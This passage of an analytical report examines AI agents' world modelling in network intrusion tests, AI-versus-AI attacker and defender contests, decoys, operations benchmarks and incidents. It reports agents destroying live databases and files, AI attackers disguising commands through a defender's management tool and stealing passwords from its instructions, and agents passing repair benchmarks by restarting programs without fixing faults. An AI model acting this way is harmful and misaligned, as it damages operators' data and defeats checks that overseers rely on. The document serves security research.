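These differences matter less to an intruder who can start again. In The Last Ones, the network was the same in every run but the results differed, presumably because the agent made different choices. A new run, unlike the repeated attacks on a single machine in Hoffmann's example, can therefore succeed where the last one failed. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, an intruder has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

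Scores that count the best of several attempts can make an agent look more reliable than it is. With three attempts, as in Deng and colleagues' tests, an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would score about 66%. That score is a fair measure of the danger from an intruder who can keep trying, but not of how well the agent keeps track of the network on a typical run.

### Accurate predictions or persistent trial

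An agent might succeed because it has an accurate model of the network, or because it keeps trying things until something works. Zero Energy gave persistence a good chance, since the models had many hours and nobody responded to their failures. Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that tries 100 ideas will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

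and it will succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about 93% of the time. A perfect record is therefore compatible with a model that is wrong about nearly every individual idea.

Persistence is much less useful if the agent can't tell when it is making progress. Imagine an attack with ten steps, where the agent can think of 20 plausible actions at each step and only one of them works. If it learns nothing until the end, it has

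$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

sequences to try. If it recognises each correct step as soon as it takes it, it needs at most 200 attempts. Quick feedback makes most of this difference, but the agent still has to understand the feedback. It must see why access to a new machine brings it closer to its goal, and it must remember which actions have already failed. Many of the agents that Deng and colleagues studied could not do this reliably.

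The differences between models also suggest that persistence alone does not explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost were 36% and 39% of GPT-6 Astra's. Since the cost fell almost as much as the time, the newer model probably did less work to reach the same result, unless the price of each token also fell. An agent that predicts better would waste fewer attempts, but the savings could also come from writing commands with fewer mistakes, which needs no better understanding of the network.

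Both explanations apply to the experiments that AISI observed. An agent that forms a hypothesis and tests it is using trial and error to improve its model, as in the earlier example of the service that kept timing out. Similarly, in one of Irregular's tests on a phone, GPT-6 Astra tried a method on databases of its own before using it on the target. It had less to predict because these trials showed it what would happen.

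An agent's success can also depend partly on its scaffold. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm tested the models on a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models. A successful intrusion is therefore evidence about the model and scaffold together, rather than a direct measurement of what the language model knows.

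An agent's final score is not enough to determine how accurate its model of the network is. Testers could learn more by asking the agent to predict the result of each action before taking it, or by comparing a map it draws at the end with the real network. They could also limit the number of failed attempts, because an agent that can't keep starting again has to know how likely each action is to fail.

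## Defenders who detect and adapt

When an intruder scans a network that nobody is watching, the results stay useful until somebody happens to change something. If a defender is watching, the scan itself may prompt them to close the route the intruder just found, change a password or plant a decoy. To predict what the network will look like in ten minutes, the intruder has to estimate what the defender has noticed and how they will respond.

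### From a POMDP to a game

In a POMDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action. A partially observable stochastic game adds other players, whose goals may conflict with the agent's. For an intruder (player 1) and a defender (player 2), it consists of

$$(S, A_1, A_2, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, T, O, R_1, R_2, \gamma)$$

Each player has its own actions, observations and rewards, and the next state depends on both players' actions. Let $h_2$ be everything the defender has observed so far, and let $\pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)$ be the probability that the defender then takes action $a_2$. The probability that the intruder's action $a_1$ leads to state $s'$ is

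$$\sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The intruder usually knows neither $h_2$ nor the defender's policy $\pi_2$. If it knew $\pi_2$ and the policy never changed, it could treat $h_2$ as part of the hidden state, and the game would become a POMDP again. This reduction fails if the defender changes policy after working out what the intruder is likely to do.

Suppose two routes lead to a database and a firewall blocks one of them, with either route equally likely to be blocked. An intruder has time for two attempts. If nobody is watching, this is an easy POMDP. The intruder tries one route and, if that fails, takes the other, so it always gets in.

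Now suppose that a failed attempt alerts a defender, who can block only one route at a time but may move the block before the second attempt. The intruder's overall chance of getting in is:

| Intruder's plan if the first attempt fails | The defender leaves the block | The defender moves the block |
|---|---|---|
| Try the other route | 100% | 50% |
| Try the same route again | 50% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 75% | 75% |

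The plan that never fails in the POMDP does worst against a defender who expects it. If the intruder knows that this defender moves the block 80% of the time, the intruder should try the same route again, which gives a 90% chance of success overall. If the two sides are equally good at anticipating each other, both should choose at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

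An intruder has to consider what the defender knows as well as what the defender usually does. If nobody reads the alert, the block stays where it is, and an intruder that expected it to move will fail.

### Test networks with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues measured how much difference an AI defender makes. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI and makes alias2-mini, one of the two defending models. The other was Claude Opus 4.6, which also played the attacker in every defended test.

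The researchers first let the attacker work alone and then repeated the attack with a defender on the same network. On one set of networks, they hid flags, files that prove an intruder has reached a machine, and gave the attacker an hour to find them. The defender protected either a single machine or all of them:

| Machines defended | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
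|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine did little good because the attacker could usually go through another with the same weakness.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that, across all their test networks, attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without a defender and 0–55% with one. The 55% comes from a simulated company network where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. The second range is too favourable to the defenders because it leaves out a run on that network in which the smaller defending model failed, as well as the tests with one defended machine, in which the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags.

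On the company network, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The results were:

| Defender | Time until the attack ended | Machines taken over, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
| alias2-mini | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |

Opus 4.6, the defender, changed all the users' passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found a new administrator password in its records. Opus 4.6 had predicted that old passwords would be dangerous, but had not accounted for what an intruder could learn from the record of the defender's actions.

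alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It also removed some malware that the larger model had missed. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that instructions written for Opus 4.6 put the smaller model at a disadvantage. That is possible, but they did not test other instructions, and most of them have a commercial interest in the model.

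On a second network, a military exercise with about 15 machines, the attacker took over nothing against either defender. Without a defender, it had taken over every machine, but that required about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the first four hours without a defender, when the attacker took over only three machines. alias2-mini contributed little to the result, since it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attacker.

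The attackers were also easier to detect than a careful human might be. They had instructions to be stealthy, but they set off thousands of alerts by scanning widely and guessing thousands of passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how well the defenders detect intruders.

### Twenty contests on two networks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reports 20 further contests on the same company and military networks. Opus 4.6 again played the attacker, this time imitating five well-known government-linked hacking groups. Each imitation faced each of the two defending models on each network, and each contest lasted about six hours.

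Attackers won all ten contests on the company network and none on the military network, although one attacker took over two military machines after a defender's session had ended. The choice of defender never changed who won, but it affected the damage. On the company network, attackers took over an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. The second figure is close to the 11 machines lost with no defender, so alias2-mini's earlier failure was probably not just bad luck.

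Early detection did not help much. The fastest detection took about eight minutes, but the attacker in that contest went on to take over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. Preparation helped more. Attackers did the least damage where the defender had changed important passwords before the attacker arrived.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the networks' topology decided the outcomes. The military network consists of isolated sections, while an intruder in the company network can move around fairly freely. This is plausible, but the company network also had preset passwords on important systems, and comparing two networks cannot separate these causes. The contests also don't show that the military network would hold indefinitely. The researchers argue that more time would have made no difference because the attackers had started repeating themselves. But a fresh session can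 break such a loop, and when this network had no defender, the attacker that finally took it over needed several sessions.

These results only partly show how well an intruder must understand the defender. None of the attackers used the usual hiding methods, even when imitating groups known for stealth. They still won on the company network, so a poor model of the defender was good enough there. On the military network, it is unclear whether a better model would have helped, because much of the protection did not depend on the defender's actions.

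In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over a tool that the defender used to manage its machines. Commands sent through that tool looked like the defender's own work. The attackers may have wanted the tool for this disguise, or simply because it controlled so many machines.

Balassone and colleagues suggest training attackers and defenders by letting them play against each other repeatedly. Under some conditions, this moves both sides towards a Nash equilibrium, though the time required grows exponentially in the worst case. They also note that real defenders are not guaranteed 30 minutes to prepare. Real defenders also can't be sure whether an intruder is already inside.

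### The defender's knowledge of the network

Defenders start with much more knowledge of the network than attackers. In both studies, the attackers had to discover the network for themselves, while the defenders began with access to the monitoring systems. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defenders also received a map and the administrators' passwords.

*Blue wins if we cheat (and that's fair)*, a conference talk by Khanna (2026), describes a direct test of this advantage. An AI defender with only general knowledge of security lost badly to an AI attacker. Khanna then gave the defender a list of the machines, legitimate accounts, most valuable systems and existing alarms, and the outcome changed, although the attacker and the network stayed the same. The talk's published description gives no figures, so it is hard to know how large or reliable the effect was.

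A defender with a map must also be able to use it well. On the company network, alias2-mini had the same information as Opus 4.6 but did much worse. Defenders also have to interpret their observations correctly, which can depend on details as small as a log's format. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) recorded one simulated attack in three log formats and gave each version to a simple rule-based defender. The defender detected all five stages of the attack in every format, but when one format put a program and its network connections in separate rows, it could link only three stages to the right program or machine. A second defender that matched up the rows linked all five. The attack and the evidence were the same in each case, so the first defender's problem was its model of how events produce observations.

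The advantage disappears if the intruder can read the defender's information. In one early test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, both agents ran on the same computer. The attacker found the administrators' passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get around its protections. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

### Decoys

Decoys attack an intruder's world model directly, by giving it false observations. They can also tell the defender that an intruder is present. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated these two benefits in experiments in November 2026. The target was a mock records service that leaked a genuine access key, which an AI agent could use to export the records. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions:

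| Condition | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service detected the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The leak is open | 20 | 0 |
| The leak is closed | 0 | 0 |
| A fake key replaces the leaked one | 0 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak. The decoy added detection, which could help a defender stop the same intruder from trying another attack. But the experiment used one target and a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the instructions told the agent where to look. Even for that model, having no successes in 20 sessions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

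A decoy's position also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the genuine leak, and a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them. It found the real key and exported the records in six requests. An intruder with a working route has no reason to explore, so it may never come across a decoy placed elsewhere.

Defenders usually assume that legitimate users never touch a decoy. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used the fake one it had found, and the service cut it off. Even rare mistakes of this kind would weaken the evidence a decoy provides. Suppose that one in 1,000 agents using a service is an intruder, and that 95% of intruders and 1% of legitimate agents use the fake key. The probability that an agent using it is an intruder is

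$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

More than 90% of the agents caught would be innocent, so Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as blocking an agent for 15 minutes.

Other studies found that deception can prevent break-ins as well as detect them. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) combined decoys with a system that moves suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 of 40 with it. A different attacking system broke into 15 of 20 new applications without the defence and none with it. In 30 of its 120 attempts against defended applications, that attacking system reported a planted secret as genuine. Roh and colleagues also cite a study in which decoys reduced attackers' success rate only from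 95.8% to 79.2%, and another in which attackers compromised no real targets in 15 tasks.

### Security products that change their own behaviour

A defender may also rely on software that adapts on its own. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested AI agents that chose settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product that detects attacks and can block them automatically. They work for Horizon3.ai, whose product carried out the attacks on a network of eight machines.

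Before the agents changed anything, the researchers ran baseline attacks to see what the product did by itself. It made 111 automatic blocks on 18 May and 991 on 20 May, with the same settings on the same network. It had also begun to use kinds of block not seen in the earlier records.

Alerts from earlier tests may explain part of the change, since they raise the product's estimate of the risk to each machine. After the second pair of trials, the researchers started clearing this history between runs, and the next two baselines produced 2 and 71 blocks. Those figures are much lower but still far apart. The baseline attacks also varied in length, so the product's behaviour may not account for the whole difference.

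This makes it hard to evaluate a defending agent. If blocks increase after the agent changes a setting, the cause may be the new setting or a change in the product's own response. Counting each type of block separately helps distinguish the two. The rules that the agents had switched on accounted for less than 2% of recorded blocks, though the product's records probably undercount these. Almost all the others came from the product's automatic system, and the researchers could not inspect how that system chose what to block.

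It also weakens one of software's main advantages, the ability to practise on a copy. An intruder could buy the same security product and rehearse against it, but the new copy would lack the target's alert history, so the two might respond differently to the same action even with identical settings.

### Physical opponents

People in the physical world adapt to their opponents too. The example with two routes has almost the same structure as a penalty kick in football, where the kicker chooses a side and the goalkeeper tries to guess which. A burglar who tries a locked door may cause a guard to change route. The presence of an opponent therefore separates contested tasks from uncontested ones, and each kind exists in both domains:

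| | Nobody opposes the agent | An opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Writing a sorting program | Breaking into a guarded network |
| Physical | Loading a dishwasher | Scoring against a goalkeeper |

The claim that software demands less world modelling is most persuasive for the two tasks in the left column. It would be misleading to conclude that digital environments are harder by comparing a guarded network with a dishwasher, or that they are easier by comparing a sorting program with a penalty kick. For the question of danger, it is better to compare breaking into a guarded network with breaking into a guarded building, because both intruders must predict what the defenders will notice and how they will react.

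Digital defenders can still act much faster than a guard who has to walk to the door, and they can act in many places at once. One of the AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* secured all six machines on a small network within three minutes. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, the service refused an attacker's request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy. But digital intruders can be just as fast, and they can often start again from another address after a defender blocks them, whereas a burglar who gets caught usually can't.

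### Models not yet tested against skilled defenders

The strongest models produced their best-known intrusion results, on The Last Ones and Zero Energy, without an opponent.

The studies with defenders used weaker or older attackers, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and their defenders were AI agents, decoys or security products. None tested an attacking model against a skilled human team. A model has defended against human attackers at least once, in March 2025, when Anthropic entered Claude in a college competition where the organisers attacked the teams' networks live.

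There appear to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview against skilled defenders who respond during the attack. These models might do much better than Opus 4.6 did on the military network, because they are better at finding their way through networks. They might also set off just as many alerts, because a model has little reason to avoid detection in a test that nobody is monitoring.

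## How AI agents perform in running production systems

An operator's agent starts with much of the information an intruder has to discover, and usually nobody is working against it. If any software task demands little world modelling, this one should. But the operator's task, which engineers call site reliability engineering, is also stricter, because the agent has to repair a live service without causing further harm, while an intruder needs only one sequence of actions that works.

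Two common kinds of failure don't fit the simplest model of a service, in which each part either works or is broken, the monitoring system shows which, and fixing the broken part restores the service.

### Gray failure

A gray failure is a partial fault in a component that its users notice but its monitor does not detect. Peng Huang and six co-authors described the problem in 2017. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists some of their examples, including slow performance, memory leaks and randomly lost messages. In *Gray Failure* (2024), a talk about Microsoft's cloud service, Li and Huang attribute major breakdowns in cloud systems to subtle faults like these more than to outright crashes. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that passes every test run inside its data centre, while users outside cannot get through an overloaded firewall for an hour.

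Suppose that a faulty server drops 1% of requests at random. Its monitor sends one test request a minute and raises an alarm after three failures in a row. The average wait for an alarm is about

$$\frac{1}{0.01^3} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ minutes},$$

or nearly two years. Meanwhile, a customer who opens a page that needs 50 requests has a 39% chance that at least one of them fails.

An agent can misread this server even if it knows such faults exist. If it starts with a 50% estimate that the server is faulty and sees one test succeed, the estimate should fall only to 49.7%, because a faulty server passes 99% of tests. An agent that treats the successful test as proof of health has a wrong model of how the server's state affects test results.

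### Metastable failure

Bronson and colleagues described the second kind of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary event overloads a system, and the overload sustains itself after the event ends.

Charapko (2024) uses the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. Suppose that users' programs wait one second for an answer and then try once more. The service works through its queue in order and can't tell which users have given up. A burst of traffic now doubles the number of new requests for five seconds:

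| Time | New requests per second | Repeated requests per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 seconds | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 3 to 5 seconds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 5 to 6 seconds | 750 | 1,500 | 6,750 |
| 6 to 60 seconds | 750 | 750 | 33,750 |

After three seconds, every answer arrives too late, so every user sends a second request. The burst ends at five seconds, but 750 users per second now produce 1,500 requests, and the queue keeps growing. If $L$ is the number of new requests per second, the queue shrinks only when

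$$2L < 1{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad L < 500.$$

That is also the threshold in Charapko's example. The service easily handled 750 requests per second before the burst but can't recover at that load.

The program, the machines and the number of new requests are the same a minute after the burst as before it. Only the queue is different, so an agent that leaves the queue out of its model will wrongly expect the service to recover by itself. The server is completing more requests per second than before, but none of the answers reach anyone in time, a state Brooker (2021) describes as "Up, but down" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*.

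Adding 20% more machines would not be enough, because the service needs to handle more than 1,500 requests per second. Turning away users until only 400 new requests arrive per second would clear the queue in about three minutes. A restart that empties the queue would work almost at once. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), says metastability is an important reason why restarting systems helps so often.

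Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Metastable failures accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in over 55% of them. When engineers made changes without understanding the failure, the changes sometimes made it worse or led to later incidents.

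Companies accept the risk in exchange for greater capacity, according to the same study. If a database can handle 300 requests per second, adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000. But if the cache fails at that load, the database suddenly receives ten times what it can handle. Engineers can't easily work out in their heads how close a system is to this kind of collapse. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends queueing models, simulators and emulators, which keep the world model in a tool rather than in the engineer's head.

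### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began when an automatic system erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | Programs can no longer find the database |
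| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the missing addresses as the cause |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 AM | They limit new work and begin restarting some management servers |
| 5:28 AM | The management system has recovered |
| 10:36 AM | Customers can start new virtual machines normally |
| 2:20 PM | The outage ends |

The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but the outage continued for almost twelve hours after that. Each physical server needed a lease (a temporary registration with the management system), and renewing it required the database. Many leases expired during the first part of the outage. When the database came back, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies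 before finding one that worked.

Later that morning, the monitoring system began using new machines before their network settings had arrived. Its checks therefore sometimes failed on healthy equipment, the opposite of a gray failure. The automatic response removed that equipment from service, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers solved the problem by switching off the automatic response.

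### Benchmarks for diagnosis and repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live but artificial systems. Each system runs applications such as a hotel booking service under Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and manages programs across many machines. The researchers introduce a fault, and the agent can read logs and measurements, submit a diagnosis and then change the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist, and its grades matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 cases. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered.

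The researchers also ran every problem with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. Each agent had three runs per problem:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
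| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise made every agent less accurate at diagnosis. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing. Those agents already had the observation they needed but failed to revise their belief.

The agents did worst on 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of runs on problems from the older AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks, but in only 28.2% of runs on the new ones. Oddly, its score on the new problems was higher with noise, at 48.7%. The 28.2% and 48.7% scores are rough estimates because each comes from only 39 runs.

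In one new problem, a machine intermittently failed to read from its disk. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. In a metastable problem, users' programs waited only 50 milliseconds for an answer and could retry 30 times, so 3,000 requests per second could become up to 93,000 attempts per second. The researchers then set off the failure by briefly overloading the processor. Across all the metastable problems, no agent identified both interacting causes. Codex once found the shortage of computing resources but dismissed the retry settings as a side effect.

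These agents could inspect the systems freely, so the results suggest that they lacked a good model of how applications, hardware and users affect one another. However, they used older AI models than those that solved Zero Energy, and newer ones may do much better.

The older benchmarks are less informative. AIOpsLab splits an incident into detecting, locating, explaining and repairing the fault, and scores each separately. Clark and colleagues report that in both AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find the program that causes the fault and switch it off. An agent can also pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert clears, without fixing the fault.

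Leading models scored below 50% on a version of ITBench launched in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026). The agent has to name the components responsible for a failure using a saved snapshot of the system (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*). It therefore can't try a repair and see what happens, whereas an agent on a live system often can.

OpenRCA is a benchmark in which models must find the cause of a failure from tens of gigabytes of logs and measurements. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of its cases. OpenRCA's own agent explores the data by writing and running Python programs, but *EviRCA* (2026) found this approach costly and unstable. EviRCA instead uses a conventional program to extract the evidence and leaves only the final reasoning to the language model.

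An agent may still fail when it has the right evidence. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) distinguishes agents that lack a disciplined way of working through the evidence from agents that don't know which pattern of measurements points to which fault. Better instructions could help the first kind, but the second needs knowledge about the system, some of which may be known only to its administrators.

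### Correct results without correct explanations

An agent can repair a system without understanding what was wrong. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 78.5% of runs without noise, but it both repaired the system and diagnosed the problem correctly in only 54.8%. About 30% of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. It averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

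Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. In some runs, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In others, it saw that the problem remained, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus can also undo a failed attempt, which makes repeated attempts safer. These results support the claim that feedback can make up for a weak world model, although a correct diagnosis still raised the agents' chance of a successful repair by 25 to 46 percentage points.

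Agents can also reach the right diagnosis by luck. According to *DataTrace*, OpenRCA's successor checks the steps of the explanation as well as the final answer, and a large share of correct answers lacked proper support. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which agents named both the faulty component and the cause but scored zero on collecting the relevant evidence. An agent might guess correctly because certain faults are common, but it would then do worse on an unusual one.

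When agents have little evidence, they may invent a cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested language models on written incident reports. In one case, a model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The wrong answer still scored well because the automatic scoring gave credit for words that also appeared in the correct one.

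### Terminal recordings and security logs

Much everyday operations work takes place in a terminal, where commands and results are text. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned 80,870 public recordings of terminal sessions into 1,530 tasks and manually checked 200 of them. An agent receives a description of the required result and works in an isolated copy of a suitable system. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.5% of the checked tasks in May 2026.

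On average, the models completed 87.5% of software setup tasks, but only 39.3% of debugging and testing tasks and 28.1% of tasks that involved making programs run faster. Failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones, so the agents often kept working without making progress.

In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution. In one task that required a DjVu document, the agent spent 56 rounds building the file by hand, although the machine already had two programs for making such files. The agent failed because it didn't know, or didn't consider, what tools its environment provided. Hidden state was not the cause, since the agent could have found these programs.

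Chu and colleagues also compared the models' scores with their scores on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks experts wrote by hand. The correlation was only 0.20, which they take as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Language model agents did poorly at searching security logs for an intruder in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), even though the evidence was text and they could read all of it. The agents had to mark every malicious event in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, which came from 106 real attack procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8% of these events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every type of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of the 13 types, and the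 other four models reached it for none.

A larger run with 11 models had the same overall result, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Opus 4.6 was again the best, but MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives its average score as 46%. The two figures may measure different things. If an agent finds 10 of 1,000 events of one type and 9 of 10 events of another, its average across the two types is 45.5%, but it has found only 1.9% of all events.

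Kumar, who runs the security software company Simbian, told MSSP Alert that defence is harder than offence because defenders see only partial traces of an attacker. The benchmark doesn't directly compare defence with offence, and it gives agents less help than the defenders in the previous section had. The newest models appear to have no published scores. The results do show that an agent can read all the evidence and still fail if it doesn't know which few records matter.

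### Agents that damaged live data

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for the test database. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, and backups saved only part of the data. Test and live databases are easy to confuse because developers want them to be similar. Both may accept the same commands and contain the same tables, so an agent may have to check the connection settings to tell them apart.

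The AWS outage also began with a program acting on false information, though this program was conventional automation and not a language model. Several copies of the program updated DynamoDB's addresses. One copy checked that its plan was the newest but was then delayed. In the meantime, a second copy applied a newer plan, and the first overwrote it with the old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, although it was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared. The first copy's check had been accurate, but another program then changed the state, and AWS explains that the check was out of date by the time the first copy acted.

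AI agents can also cause damage too quickly for a person to stop them. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) describes an agent in the programming tool Cursor that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted the files. At that speed, someone who took ten seconds to notice would have lost more than 4,600 files. Quick feedback is little help to an agent or its supervisor when an action can't be undone.

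Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. The count alone also can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because that depends on how many tasks they completed safely.

### World modelling, permission and caution

A false belief is rarely the only reason for these accidents. The agent that destroyed the developer's database had a wrong model of its environment, but it also had permission to delete live data. Rehearsing a migration on a test database would not require that permission. In another case, described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season from a production server. A backup that the agent had no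 access to would have been safe from it, whatever the agent believed about the files.

An agent may also have a reasonably accurate model and act too carelessly on it. Suppose that deleting the live database would cost a company $1 million and that checking which database the agent is connected to costs $1. If $p$ is the probability that it is the test database, skipping the check is worthwhile only if

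$$(1-p) \times \$1{,}000{,}000 < \$1, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.999999.$$

If an agent is 99% sure that deleting the database is safe, and is right 99% of the time when it feels that sure, its belief is well calibrated. Deleting the database without checking is then a failure of caution. If the agent is 99.9999% sure but wrong one time in a hundred, its world model is at fault. The damage is the same in both cases, and the agent's own explanation afterwards is weak evidence of which one occurred, as with the agent that targeted real developers.

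These accidents weaken the sceptical argument that an agent with a poor world model can do little harm. Deleting a database can take a single command, and a false belief can make an agent more likely to run it. But to carry out a long attack deliberately, an agent has to be right about many things in a row.

Limiting an agent's permissions can also reduce how much it needs to model. An agent that can delete only test data doesn't have to know which database is live to avoid destroying it. Operators can often set such limits with a few lines of configuration, but someone has to know which data are live and which actions the agent will need. An agent that repairs live systems needs permission to change them, so it still has to predict what its repairs will do.

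## Keeping track of state outside the model

To predict what a repair or an attack will do, an agent has to keep track of what it has already found and changed. A language model doesn't retain this information between steps, so at each step the scaffold sends it the goal, the earlier commands and their output. When this text no longer fits in the model's context window, the scaffold has to leave something out. Even before that, the model may overlook facts in the text. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

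Tool output quickly fills a model's context window. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes a run in which 108 commands produced about 54,000 tokens. Nearly a fifth of that was a long list of file paths from a single command. Scaffolds therefore store what the agent has learned outside the window and give the model only the parts it seems to need.

### Files, trees and graphs

Coding agents mostly keep track of state in ordinary files. Claude Code and Codex read a project's standing instructions from a text file, and an agent can keep a to-do list in another. The code itself records most of the work done so far. Version control stores each saved version with a note about the change, so an agent can look up or reverse an edit that is no longer in its context window. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold usually has the model summarise the session and then continues from the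 summary. This is easy to do, but the model has to predict which details will matter later.

An intruder has no such project folder, so developers had to design a record. *PentestGPT* (2023) was an early attempt, made when the standard GPT-4 could read only 8,000 tokens at once. In its developers' first trials, lost context caused the most failures, with 74 cases compared with 55 for badly written commands. To address this, they added a task tree, whose branches were the services to test and whose leaves were individual tasks marked as done, failed or still to do. The model rewrote the tree after each result, and a check confirmed that only the leaves had changed, because one result should not alter the rest of the plan. A person typed in all the commands.

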